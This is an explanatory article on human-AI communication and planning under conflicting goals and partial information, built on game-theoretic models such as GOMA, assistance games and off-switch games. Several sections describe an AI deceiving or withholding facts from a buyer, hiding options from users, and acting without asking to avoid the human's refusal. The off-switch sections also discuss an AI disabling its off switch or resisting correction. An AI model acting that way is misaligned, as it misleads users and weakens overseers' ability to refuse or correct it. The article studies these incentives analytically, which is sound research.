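# Human-AI communication and planning under conflicting goals or partial information

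## What does a cooperative model of communication take for granted?

Human-AI communication and planning is the study of how a person and an artificial agent exchange information and choose actions that affect them both. It draws on game theory, the philosophy of language, and robotics, where a machine has to plan around what others are about to do. Researchers often assume that the human and the AI want the same outcome and that each can believe what the other says. Both assumptions can fail. An AI may serve a company whose interests differ from the user's, and even an AI that shares the user's goal may know something the user doesn't, or the reverse. Conflicting goals and private information produce different failures, but an observer may not be able to tell them apart. For example, advice that omits an important fact may come from a dishonest adviser or an ill-informed one.

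The *sender* is the party who knows something and sends a message, and the *receiver* is the party who reads it and acts. Either can be the human or the AI.

### A car, a buyer and an adviser

Suppose a buyer asks an AI for advice about a used car, and the AI has an inspection record showing that the gearbox is close to failure. In the formal models, the AI wants something only in the sense that it chooses actions according to a *utility function*, which gives every outcome a number, higher for better. If the buyer and the AI have the same utility function, they have a *common payoff* and their goals cannot conflict. *Private information* is what only one of them knows. It can be about the world, such as the state of the gearbox, or about the knower's own preferences, such as the buyer's unmentioned plan to tow a caravan.

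Communication is easiest when the human and the AI share a payoff and have read the same record, because neither has much left to tell the other. If they are planning a repair, the AI may still get the costs wrong, or each may assume that the other has booked the mechanic, but these are mistakes of reasoning and coordination.

If only the AI has the record and the two still share goals, the buyer depends on the AI to mention the gearbox. The AI may leave it out because it assumes the buyer already knows, or bury it among forty other facts. It may also misread the record and pass on the error. And because the AI does not know about the caravan, it cannot tell which facts matter most.

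Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured losses of this kind in *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*. They gave agents run by language models (the text-generating programs behind chatbots) a shared reward, split the relevant facts between them and let them talk. One task was to choose a menu using partial written descriptions of the guests' tastes. Pairs of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.1 earned on average 55.95 points out of 100, while a single agent with all the facts earned 90.67. Much of the gap arose because only 60% of the pairs' menus met the task's constraints, and the rest scored zero. When the facts were numbers that divided cleanly between the two agents, pairs did almost as well as a single agent (95.60 against 96.71). Wang and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning, so the figures are a poor guide to how current systems would do at their best. But because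 the agents shared a reward, neither could gain by misleading the other, so conflict explains none of the loss.

In the next case, both can read the record again, but the AI's utility rises with the price the buyer pays. The AI has nothing to gain by lying about the gearbox, but it still pushes for a high price while the buyer pushes for a low one, and they may fail to agree on a sale that would have suited both. The buyer should give less weight to a recommendation to sign today, and can check it against the record.

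The hardest case combines the two problems, because the AI gains from the sale and only it has read the record. It can say that the gearbox is sound when it believes otherwise. This is *deception*, which means causing or maintaining a belief that the sender takes to be false. The AI can also talk truthfully about the new tyres and leave out the gearbox. This is withholding, which needs a separate name because an AI may also do it for innocent reasons. A buyer who foresees all this cannot tell from the statement "the gearbox is sound" whether it is true, and may walk away from a good car, in which case everyone loses, including honest advisers.

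### Beliefs about beliefs

To decide whether to mention the gearbox, the AI needs to estimate what the buyer already thinks. Formal models represent what someone thinks as a *belief*, a probability distribution over the ways the world might be, and how they decide as a *policy*, a rule that turns beliefs into actions.

Planning researchers often use the tiger game to illustrate planning under partial information. A player faces two doors, one hiding a prize and the other a tiger. Opening the prize door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. The player can also listen, which loses 1 point and reveals the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. If the player starts from even odds and hears a growl from the left, their belief that the tiger is on the left rises to 0.85. Opening the right door then has an expected utility of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so listening again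 is better. A second growl from the left raises the belief to about 0.97, and the expected utility of opening the right door to about 6.7. A sensible policy is therefore to listen until the growls agree often enough.

Adding a second player gives the first a reason to think about what the other believes and will do, because whenever anyone opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side and earlier growls no longer help locate it. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) introduces a formalism for this, the interactive partially observable Markov decision process, or I-POMDP. An ordinary POMDP describes one agent that acts on imperfect observations of its surroundings. In an I-POMDP, the agent also has beliefs about a model of the other agent, which includes that agent's beliefs, preferences and abilities. Such a representation of another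 party is called a *mental model*. In the two-player tiger game, the first player can hear the other player's door creak, which is good evidence that the tiger has moved, so a player with a mental model of the other starts collecting growls again from scratch.

These beliefs are nested. At level zero, the AI has a belief about the gearbox. At level one, it also has a belief about what the buyer believes about the gearbox, and at level two, about what the buyer believes the AI believes. Because the nesting could continue forever, exact solutions generally can't be computed, and modellers stop after a few levels. *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2022) observes that most work on human-AI interaction avoids deep nesting and that people rarely reason through many levels either. It also points out that, in the systems it surveys that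 correct or extend a person's understanding of a task, the designers implicitly assume that the AI's model of the person's mental model matches the actual one.

Nested beliefs do not presuppose goodwill. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi designed the I-POMDP for self-interested agents whose objectives may conflict, and contrast it with team models in which all agents share one reward function. Zahedi and colleagues likewise place no restriction on how the two parties' objectives relate. A swindler needs a mental model of the victim as much as a teacher needs one of the pupil. Something besides nested beliefs must therefore make a model of communication cooperative.

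### Grice's principle

In the philosophy of language, a cooperative model of communication takes for granted that speakers expect one another to cooperate. Paul Grice began from the observation that conversations are usually cooperative to some degree (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Paul Grice*). Under his cooperative principle of 1975, speakers should contribute what the accepted purpose of the exchange requires at that stage. The principle covers maxims of quantity (say enough and no more), quality (do not say what you believe false or lack evidence for), relation (be relevant) and manner (be clear). Davies (2000) gives the example of someone who asks whether there is another pint of milk and hears, "I'm going to the supermarket in five minutes." The hearer concludes that the milk has run out and that more is coming, though the speaker has said neither. This conclusion follows only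 if the reply was meant to help. A buyer who asks about a car's gearbox and hears that the car had a full service in March will reason in the same way, and an AI with a stake in the sale could exploit that without saying anything false. Asher and Lascarides argue in *Strategic conversation* (2013) that models built on strong cooperation do not apply where motives diverge, as in cross-examination or political debate.

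### GOMA, a cooperative communicator in equations

Grice's principle is informal. *GOMA* (Ying, Jha and colleagues, 2024) gives a version of the cooperative speaker that a computer can run, so we can see exactly where it assumes cooperation. In the method, Goal-Oriented Mental Alignment, a robot assistant decides at each moment whether to tell a person something, ask something or stay silent. Ying and colleagues reason that two partners with the same beliefs and the same goal would arrive at the same joint plan. Since nobody can align two minds on everything, the robot should talk only about what changes the plan.

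The robot's side of the model is a two-level I-POMDP. It contains beliefs about the physical world, about what the human believes about that world, and about the human's goal. The robot represents the human's beliefs as a collection of guesses and updates each by working out what the human could have seen from where they stand.

GOMA also assumes a shared goal. In one version of the set-up, the human and robot share a known task. In the other, the robot infers the task from the person's behaviour using Bayes' rule. The probability of each candidate goal rises in proportion to how well it explains the person's last action and last message, so someone who asks for help and then walks towards the plates makes "set the table" more likely. A language model makes this inference. The robot then adopts the inferred goal as its own, and GOMA assumes the human knows this. In most earlier *assistance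 games*, where only the human knows the utility function and the AI must learn it while acting, both parties see the whole world, whereas in GOMA neither sees all of it.

The robot may speak only about what it knows. Ying and colleagues divide the world into parts, such as the location of each object, and count a belief about one part as knowledge if its entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread, is below a threshold. When a sender shares this knowledge, the *merge rule* replaces the receiver's belief about that part with the sender's and leaves the receiver's other beliefs unchanged.

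Finally, the robot gives each possible message a score:

reward for sharing = KL(human's plan after the message ‖ human's plan before it) − C

C is a fixed penalty for speaking. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution differs from another. For a new plan P and an old plan Q over actions a, it is the sum over all actions of P(a) × ln[P(a)/Q(a)]. It equals zero when the plans are identical. Both plans are the robot's estimates, averaged over its guesses about the human. The robot scores questions the same way, except that the formula uses the robot's plan. Silence scores zero, and the robot picks the option with the highest score.

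Take a person who wants a glass and will look in the fridge with probability 0.9 and in the cabinet with probability 0.1. The robot knows that the glass is in the cabinet. If it says so, the person will look in the cabinet with probability 0.99 and in the fridge with probability 0.01. The divergence is

0.99 × ln(0.99/0.1) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.9) ≈ 2.27 − 0.05 = 2.22 nats,

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The robot speaks if C is below 2.22 and no other message scores higher. Had the glass been in the fridge, a message to that effect would have moved the person only from 0.9 to 0.99, for a divergence of about 0.07 nats, and even a small cost would keep the robot quiet. A remark about a spoon that the person does not need changes no plan and scores −C. The formula thus reproduces a good part of Grice's maxims of quantity and relation.

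### How well it works among friends

Ying and colleagues tested GOMA in two simulated settings. The first was a version of Overcooked, a cooking game, in which a simulated human and the assistant work in separate rooms and cannot see each other's progress. Cooked food cools down, so the team is penalized if a burger is ready long before the fries. Over four recipes with ten runs each, teams with GOMA needed 46.76 steps on average, a speedup of 44.61% over one cook working alone. Their combined score for steps, messages and cold-food penalties, where lower is better, was 58.06, compared with 65.05 for teams whose assistant never spoke and 72.0 for teams whose assistant announced every finished sub-task and periodically asked for updates.

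The second setting, VirtualHome, simulates household chores such as loading a dishwasher. Across 25 scenarios, GOMA finished in 20.08 steps on average, 55.8% faster than a person alone. CoELA, an assistant run by a language model, sent about three messages per episode, all about objects it was fetching itself. Another assistant, which told the human about random objects, sent more than five messages per episode. Most of them were useless, and it did slightly better than an assistant that stayed silent.

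Twelve people then took the place of the simulated human, each completing one task alone and one with each of four assistants. GOMA again gave the largest speedup and the lowest cost, and participants rated it highest for helpfulness, understanding of their goal, and the usefulness and quantity of its messages. However, the assistant that offered random facts lost its small advantage over silence, because participants began to ignore it even though it shared their goal and was merely tedious. This matters for the merge rule because the simulated human had absorbed every message. The sample was small, and no assistant in either setting had a goal of its own or sent a false message on purpose.

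Ying and colleagues concluded that language models struggle to say things that fit the situation. Later work on simulated household tasks with shared goals partly supports this. In *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026) let two agents, each with a partial view of a house, talk while they worked. With Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet controlling the agents, dialogue almost eliminated clashes in which both chose the same action, but it lowered the task completion rate from about 71% to 53%. Neither agent had seen between 60% and 69% of the objects they mentioned, which were either invented or guesses about the future. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür count every object an agent hears about as part of its beliefs, much as GOMA's merge rule would, and by that measure talking made the two agents' beliefs about the house less alike. When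 they excluded the objects neither agent had seen, talking made those beliefs more alike. The merge rule therefore needs senders to be accurate as well as cooperative, and private information can make it fail even when the agents share goals.

*Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto et al., 2026) removed the inaccuracy by letting agents in the same room synchronise their knowledge of objects directly, without words or errors. This shortened episodes by up to 25% but hardly changed how often the agents succeeded. When each agent had to predict its partner's next action before choosing its own, the success rate fell in fifteen of sixteen combinations of model and information condition. An explicit mental model of the partner helps GOMA, whose planner computes what the partner would do, but it did not help these language models, which often predicted badly. Both studies used models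 older or smaller than the leading systems of late 2026, and it is not known how those systems would perform.

### What happens when the goals come apart

Ying and colleagues make claims only about cooperation, but we can work out from their equations, without a new experiment, which steps depend on it. To do this, we can replace the robot with the AI from the used-car example, which gains from the sale and is the only party that has the record.

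The first step to fail is the one that sets the robot's goal equal to the human's. An AI with a stake in the sale infers the buyer's goal just as accurately but pursues a different one. GOMA builds in the buyer's assumption that the AI is trying to help, and that assumption is now false. Changing this step alone would not make the AI dishonest. Its score for sharing a fact would still depend on the buyer's plan, and the failing gearbox is probably the fact that would change that plan most, so the AI would report it and lose the sale. But a designer who gave the AI its own goal would have little reason to keep a scoring rule that works against it.

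The merge rule fails next because it ignores the sender's motives. A buyer who follows it and reads that the gearbox is sound becomes as confident as the AI claims to be. The AI also uses the rule to predict how its messages will change the buyer's beliefs, so it would overestimate the effect of a warning that a wary buyer half suspects is a bargaining ploy. And because a GOMA robot merges what the human says into its own beliefs, it would believe a buyer who falsely reported a lower offer from another dealer.

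The reward has a different defect, because it measures how much the plan changes but not whether the plan improves. In the earlier example, the person looks in the fridge with probability 0.9. If the glass really is there and the robot says "cabinet", the person looks in the cabinet with probability 0.99. The divergence is again 2.22 nats, the same as for the true message, though the chance of finding the glass at the first attempt has dropped from 0.9 to 0.01. The figure is also the same for a buyer who would have declined the car with probability 0.9 and now buys it with probability 0.99. Ying and colleagues introduce the reward as a stand-in for a message's effect on the whole task, which is hard to compute. This is reasonable as long as the sender is accurate and wants what the receiver wants, since a plan that changes in response to true and relevant information usually improves.

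GOMA's robot cannot send the false message because it may share only its own knowledge. This rule limits which messages are available, so the robot never weighs honesty against anything else. *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2021) shows in simulations that, without such a rule, a speaker may lie even when it shares the listener's payoff. The speaker sends one message about how much a colour or a shape is worth, and the listener then picks one of three objects. Speakers who aimed at accurate beliefs always told the truth. Speakers who cared only about the listener's reward told the truth just 33% or 36% of the time, depending on how they weighed the options. They exaggerated, for instance by valuing circles at 2 when the true value was 1, to steer the listener to the best object on offer. Their listeners earned about twice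 as much on the spot (1.18 or 1.28, against 0.54 with the truthful speaker), but did slightly worse when they applied what they had heard to other sets of objects. Such exaggeration is deception by the definition given earlier, even though the speaker and listener had no conflict of goals.

*MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2024), a later benchmark, used GOMA's method to generate scenes in VirtualHome in which one agent asks another where something is. Some of the agents who answer are trying to help and others to hinder. A hindering agent gives an answer that contradicts its own belief, and the agent who asked still updates on it. People correctly answered 93.5% of the questions about what the agents believed and intended, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best general-purpose model of the time, correctly answered 56.4%. In one scene, Jessica knows that there is no beer in the fridge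 and sends Michael there to look for it. Gemini judged that she was helping because she had answered his question, in effect applying Grice's principle that speakers cooperate.

Models have since improved on this test. *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scores 85.45% on its own and 94.56% with a method that, unlike the merge rule, keeps a separate store of evidence for each character. The method records an utterance there as a report from a named speaker, which may be true or false. In a related test, where an object moved while a character was not looking, the separate stores raised accuracy about that character's belief from 22% to 99%. The benchmark's questions are easier than the buyer's, though, because the model is an onlooker and the questions often supply the missing premise, for example that Jessica knows what is in the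 fridge. A buyer has to act on the adviser's word without any such premise, so how far to believe it depends on what the buyer suspects about the adviser's agenda.

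## Can partial information alone lead a well-meaning AI to withhold information or skip asking?

Suppose the AI in the used-car example has no stake in the sale and wants exactly what the buyer wants. Several mathematical models show that even such an AI can sometimes do better by hiding something, or by acting without asking when it is unsure. In all of these models the human and the AI have a common payoff, so the result doesn't depend on conflicting goals.

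### Assistance games

These models are assistance games. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues introduced the basic version in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what someone wants from their actions. In CIRL, the human and the AI share a reward that depends on the state of the world, both parties' actions, and a parameter θ, which represents the human's preferences and is known only to the human. The AI starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the human act. Because both benefit when the AI learns θ, the best policies often have the human teach and the AI learn, even though no designer programmed either behavior.

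A well-meaning AI can go wrong even when the human's preferences are the only private information. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks. The robot does not know which of two shapes, A or B, the person wants. From the half-built stack, A needs a block at the side next, while B can continue with a block at the side or on top. Suppose the robot gives A a probability of b, and the person puts a block at the side. A literal-minded robot assumes that people act as if they were alone, so someone who wants A would always make this move and someone who wants B would make it half the time. By Bayes' rule, its probability for A becomes b/(b + (1 − b)/2), which equals 2b/(1 + b). If b was 0.3, this is 0.46, and the robot completes B. It also completes B if the person puts the block on top, so a person who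 wants A cannot get it with either move.

The remedy is for the robot to assume that the person chooses moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted B would then put the block on top, because that move fits only B, so a block at the side must mean the person wants A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, in one class of games, a robot that reasons this way learns the goal from a single move. Earlier researchers had objected that such a robot may be more easily misled if the person is not trying to teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that it still responds to the person's actions more than the literal-minded robot does.

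CIRL assumes that both parties see the whole world. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. In a *partially observable assistance game* (POAG), the human and the AI each choose an action at every step. Their actions and the current state determine the probabilities of the next state, and both receive the same reward, which again depends on θ. Each then gets an observation, and the two observations may differ. An *optimal policy pair* is a policy for the human and one for the AI that together earn the highest expected total reward.

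Optimal pairs are an idealisation because computing them is intractable in general, and assistance games are hard to solve even when no part of the world is hidden. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, produced assistants that did almost nothing in a building game, because moves that helped on average still sometimes earned a negative reward. The paper therefore adapted AlphaZero, which plans by searching through possible moves. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for a human and an assistant to learn near-optimal policies over repeated rounds. The results below describe the best policies, whether or not anyone can compute them.

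### Hiding options to pass on what the AI knows

An AI action is *observation interference* if another available action would have had the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward but given the human a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if someone who doesn't know the true state could produce the second from the first by dropping detail or adding noise, but couldn't produce the first from the second. For example, a full list of cars is more informative than a shortened one because someone can cross cars off the full list but can't work out the missing entries from the shortened one.

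An AI that has seen only what the human can see never needs to interfere. In one of Emmons and colleagues' examples, an AI tries to install CUDA, software that lets programs run on graphics processors, and the installation works half the time. Logging is off, but the AI can turn it on before installing. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 point if CUDA is installed and loses 2 if it is not. Without a log, running the experiment has an expected value of −0.5, so the human should skip it and score zero. With a log, the human runs it only after a successful installation, for an average of 0.5. The optimal AI therefore turns logging on, even though the log may expose its failure. By contrast, training an AI on ratings from people with a partial view can reward it for hiding such errors.

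The answer changes when the AI has private information and no way to tell the human. In a second example, the human asks for a list of CUDA versions and picks one to install. Ten versions exist, some are available, and some of those are compatible with the other software on the machine, but only the AI knows which. It cannot send a message, but it can remove versions from the list before the human sees it. A compatible version earns 1 point and anything else earns nothing.

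Suppose versions 3, 5 and 8 are available and only version 5 is compatible. If the AI leaves the list alone, a human who picks at random succeeds one time in three. If it removes the incompatible versions, the human sees only version 5 and always succeeds. Each removal is interference, because the AI could have shown the full list without penalty. Yet Emmons and colleagues prove that every optimal policy pair in this game includes such interference, even though the human plays optimally. Similarly, an AI that could only edit a page of car adverts would help the buyer by deleting the adverts for cars with failing gearboxes.

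This incentive disappears if the AI can tell the user everything it knows. It can then show the full list and say "install version 5". But Emmons and colleagues caution that their theorem assumes messages take no time or effort and are always understood, while real messages take time to read and may confuse users. They therefore expect interference to matter even for assistants that can write to their users.

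### Why more information still cannot hurt

According to a classic theorem, someone who decides alone never does worse on average by learning more, because they can ignore what they learn. The CUDA example seems to contradict this, because the human does better with a shorter list.

The contradiction disappears because the individual removals interfere but the AI's policy as a whole does not. Someone who doesn't know why versions are missing learns less from the short list than from the full one. But a human who knows that the AI removes exactly the incompatible versions can tell from the short list which versions are compatible, which the full list would not have revealed.

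Emmons and colleagues prove that every POAG has at least one optimal policy pair without interference at the level of policies. If the AI in an optimal pair hides something that another policy with the same effects on the world would reveal, the AI can switch to the revealing policy, and the human can blur the extra detail and act as before. The expected reward stays the same, so the revealing pair is also optimal. This argument depends on the common payoff. Earlier work in game theory found that when players compete, making information common knowledge can leave all of them worse off.

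When whole policies are judged, omissions can also count as interference. Suppose the AI knows that a door is locked and could show the human this by trying the handle in front of them. If it doesn't try the handle because it already knows the door is locked, it interferes at the policy level, even though it hasn't tampered with anything.

Knowing the policy also keeps the human's beliefs *calibrated*, which means that things they consider 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. A human who knows how the AI behaves in each situation can treat it as part of the environment and apply Bayes' rule. Interference leaves such a person less certain but not misled, which is why Emmons and colleagues do not call it deception. Beliefs also stay calibrated if the human has only calibrated probabilities for the AI's possible policies, or if the AI changes its policy by a rule that the human knows.

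People who do not know the policy lack this protection. In the CUDA example, they can take the list at face value and still install a working version, which earns them as high a reward as anyone. But they will wrongly conclude that some available versions do not exist for their machine.

### Disguised questions and easier choices

The AI may also interfere because the human knows something the AI needs to know. In Emmons and colleagues' example, a person chooses between two computers to run a job on. They care a lot about whether a machine is built around graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and a little about the brand of CPU. The AI knows neither preference, and must later choose between a GPU machine and a CPU machine for them. Both machines on offer today are CPU machines, so the person's choice would normally reveal only which brand they prefer.

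The AI can make one of them look like a GPU machine and watch which the human picks. It gives up at most 1 point on this first choice to avoid guessing about a later one worth 10. If the human believes the display, this is deception by the definition given earlier, even though it benefits the human. Unlike removing CUDA versions, it also counts as interference at the policy level.

The incentive arises because the human is *acting naively*, choosing whatever gives the best immediate reward when the choice does not change the state of the world. Under optimal play, the human and the AI could agree that picking the first CPU machine means "I prefer GPUs" and picking the second means the opposite, and the AI would not need to interfere. Emmons and colleagues consider such a code implausible. A more natural remedy is a channel through which the human can state the preference. Giving only the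 AI a channel does not help, because the human could not reply. With channels in both directions, some optimal pair of policies needs neither interference nor a code in the human's choices.

A third incentive can arise from human mistakes alone, without any private information. Emmons and colleagues represent these mistakes with the *Boltzmann* model, in which the probability that the human chooses an action is proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). Mistakes are more likely when the options are close in value and less likely when β is higher.

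Suppose the human must run a command with one of two flags. The worse flag is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The AI can show a full manual, which reveals the better flag and its exact value, or a short summary, which reveals only which flag is better. A human with the summary compares an expected 4 with 0. If β = 1, the expected reward is

4 × e⁴/(e⁴ + 1) ≈ 3.93.

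A human with the manual compares 7 with 0 half the time and 1 with 0 the other half, for

½ × 7 × e⁷/(e⁷ + 1) + ½ × e/(e + 1) ≈ 3.50 + 0.37 = 3.86.

The summary works better because the human picks the wrong flag about 2% of the time with it, compared with 27% after learning that the better flag is worth only 1.

Optimal play removes this incentive, since a human who never errs does equally well with either document. Adding a communication channel does not remove it, because nobody has private information to send. The effect is small, and it reverses at β = 0.5, where the manual gives about 3.71 and the summary 3.52. Emmons and colleagues prove that, in general, a sufficiently erratic Boltzmann human does at least as well with the extra information. The model leaves out the obvious reason to prefer a summary, that long documents are tiring to read. It shows only that a less detailed answer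 can be better when the human's errors depend on the stakes.

### How much should the AI hide?

Hiding an option may pass on what the AI knows, but it also prevents the human from using what they know about that option. Emmons and colleagues studied this tradeoff in a simulated game with five products. Each product's value is the sum of two scores, each drawn at random between 0 and 1. The human sees every first score. The AI sees some or all of the second scores and hides a fixed number of products, and the human then chooses among the rest by first score. The AI's best policy is to hide the products with the lowest second scores, counting any it cannot see as 0.5.

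If the human never errs, the average value of the chosen product follows from the rules:

| Products hidden | AI sees no second scores | AI sees all five second scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

An AI with no private information should hide nothing. An AI that sees the second score for all five products should hide two or three products. If it hides four, it has made the choice by itself, and the human's knowledge goes unused.

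In simulations with a Boltzmann human and 30,000 trials per setting, the AI again had a stronger incentive to hide products when it saw more second scores. When it saw two second scores and the human chose almost at random (β = 0.01), hiding four products was best. In that case, the AI did better by choosing for the human, even though it knew less. As the human became more reliable, heavy interference did more harm. Emmons and colleagues did not test this on people. They suggest that future assistants could disclose when they interfere and let users override the interference.

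### The off-switch game

An AI can also keep a human out of a decision by acting before they can object. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell modelled this in 2017 with the off-switch game. The AI can take some action, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide whether the action goes ahead. The action is worth u to both of them, and switching off is worth 0. The human knows u and the AI does not. If the human is rational, they will allow the action only when u is positive, so the AI's three options are worth

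acting: E[u]; switching off: 0; waiting: E[max(u, 0)],

where E is the average over the AI's uncertainty. Waiting is never worse than the other two. If u is equally likely to be +10 or −6, for example, acting is worth 2 and waiting is worth 5. The AI therefore keeps its off switch because the human's decision contains information it needs.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that this result weakens if the human is irrational or the AI is overconfident. An AI that can get the same information from another source may also prefer to disable the off switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. The paper also includes Ryan Carey's criticism that an AI with wrong initial assumptions about the human's values or rationality can resist correction within the same framework. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) objects to an earlier reformulation in which the AI never learns the human's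 preferences, and models the problem as a game in which actions convey information.

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removes only this assumption. The human and the AI each get a private observation about the state of the world. The AI then acts, waits or switches itself off. If it waits, the human either approves the action or switches the AI off.

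### The file-deletion example

In Garber and colleagues' main example, a human wants to delete some files with an AI's help. The computer runs operating system version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the human knows which. The AI has code written for one of these versions, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. The human and the AI share the same payoff, which is 0 if the code is not run and otherwise is as follows.

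| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the old system. Legacy code on the new system merely fails to delete the files.

If the AI always waits, the human must decide without knowing the type of code. On version 1.0 the average payoff from approving is (3 − 5)/2 = −1, so the human refuses. On version 2.0 it is (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so the human approves. Over the four combinations, the expected payoff is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

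Suppose the AI runs legacy code at once and waits only with modern code, while the human still refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0. Legacy code earns 3 or −1, and modern code earns 0 or 5, so the expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Garber and colleagues find that these two policies are the only optimal pair.

The whole gain from not asking comes from legacy code on version 1.0. That code would have worked, but a human who could not rule out modern code would have refused it. However, not asking also means the AI runs legacy code that fails half the time. If the AI could tell the human which code it had, the human would approve only the two good combinations, and the payoff would rise to (3 + 5)/4 = 2.

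### When better information means less asking

The AI's incentive to wait depends on who knows more. Garber and colleagues call one party's observation *redundant* if it adds nothing about the state of the world to what the other party has observed. If the AI's observation is redundant, there is an optimal policy pair in which the AI always waits, even if the human knows far from everything. If the human's observation is redundant, there is an optimal pair in which the AI never waits. In the original off-switch game, the AI's observation is redundant because the human knows everything the AI does and also knows u. Communication has a similar effect when one party can share its whole observation. The AI can always wait if it can tell the human everything it has observed, and it never needs to wait if the human has told it everything they have observed.

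We might conclude that an AI will wait more as the human learns more. Garber and colleagues show that this can fail between the two extremes. In a variant of the file-deletion game, the operating system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, with equal probability, and the AI knows whether the code is type A or type B:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

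If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, they refuse on anything that starts with 1 and approve on 2.0. The AI does best by always waiting, and the expected payoff is 1. If the human sees the full number, they also approve on 1.1, because the gain from type B outweighs the loss from type A. Asking about type A then becomes less attractive, because the human would allow the code on 1.1, where it does harm, and still block it on 1.0, where it would help. The AI therefore defers less, running type A without asking and waiting only with type B, and the expected payoff rises to 4/3.

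Giving the AI less information can also make it defer less. In another example, an AI offers to fix the bugs in someone's program. A novice always benefits, but an expert benefits only if there are many bugs and will otherwise refuse if asked. An AI that can distinguish few, some and many bugs acts without asking only when there are many. If it cannot tell "some" from "many", it acts without asking in both cases, because asking would let an expert refuse help that is worth having on average. The AI therefore asks less often, and the payoff falls from 11/6 to 5/3.

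A narrow communication channel can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues prove that letting the AI send one more message can make it wait less often in optimal play if it still cannot convey everything. It may use its few messages to identify the cases where the human's judgement is most valuable and act alone in the rest. In optimal play, extra information or a wider channel never lowers the common payoff, but neither guarantees that the human will decide more often.

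Deference can matter even when the payoff is higher. Garber and colleagues argue that the payoff function may not include everything the human cares about, so a policy that maximises it can still be undesirable. The model assumes the payoff is correct, so within it a higher payoff is a good reason not to worry about deference. Outside the model, the human's ability to refuse is a safeguard against a mistaken payoff function, and these examples show that this safeguard can weaken as information improves.

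Garber and colleagues find the same unexpected effects in both examples above when the human is less sophisticated and draws no conclusions from being asked. Giving such a person more information can even lower the payoff. In one small game, the pair earns 1/3 when the human sees the state in detail and 1/2 when the human sees less. An AI that could choose what this human sees would prefer to show less, which is another case of observation interference.

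### Asking someone who would not listen

In the file-deletion example, the AI skips the question because the human might wrongly refuse. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes the opposite case, in which the AI skips the question because the human would wrongly approve. A warehouse robot is about to take an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed and that the load will probably topple. The operator cannot see this and puts the chance of toppling at 30%. The robot does not know how much the operator cares about safety compared with speed.

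In the example, the grasp is worth +430 to the operator if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not. The operator therefore estimates its value at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49 and would let the robot proceed. Tong assumes that the operator learns nothing from being asked, so a question would not change this decision, but the lost time would reduce the payoff by 100. The robot predicts this and goes ahead without asking. The load then probably falls, even though both parties wanted to avoid that and the robot knew enough to prevent it.

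If the operator understands that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the question warns them, and they stop the grasp whatever they believed beforehand. The robot assigns a 50% chance to the operator being one who would want to stop, so this convention improves the expected payoff by 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96. Tong concludes that designers should make an AI's questions credible, for example by keeping them rare enough to be informative.

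Repetition can also solve the problem. The operator may become suspicious after seeing enough toppled loads, which requires no questions from the robot but does require accidents. The robot can also ask even though the operator will ignore the question this time, so that the operator knows about the hazard in the next round. Tong shows that asking in this way beats never asking if the robot thinks the operator is likely enough to want to stop, but does not work out the best mixture of the two approaches.

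### What the models assume

All these results describe ideal players in small games, and none comes from an experiment with people. Garber and colleagues assume a single decision, no penalty for asking questions, and, except in the variant just described, a rational human. Tong adds a penalty for asking and repeated rounds. POAGs can run for many steps, and Emmons and colleagues allow for human error, but only Boltzmann errors. Garber and colleagues ask how often situations like their examples arise in practice.

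In these models, both players also know the rules of the game, including how likely each state is and what the other might have observed. Optimal play further requires each player's policy to suit the other's. But a real user rarely knows when an assistant filters a list or decides not to ask.

The most important assumption is that the AI and the human share a payoff, because this guarantees that when the AI hides an option or skips a question, it does so for the human's benefit. An assistance game builds this in by scoring the AI on the human's true reward, which the AI does not know. Developers cannot score a real system that way, so they have to rely on what people report about the behaviour they see.

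## What does an AI learn when the people rating it see only part of its work?

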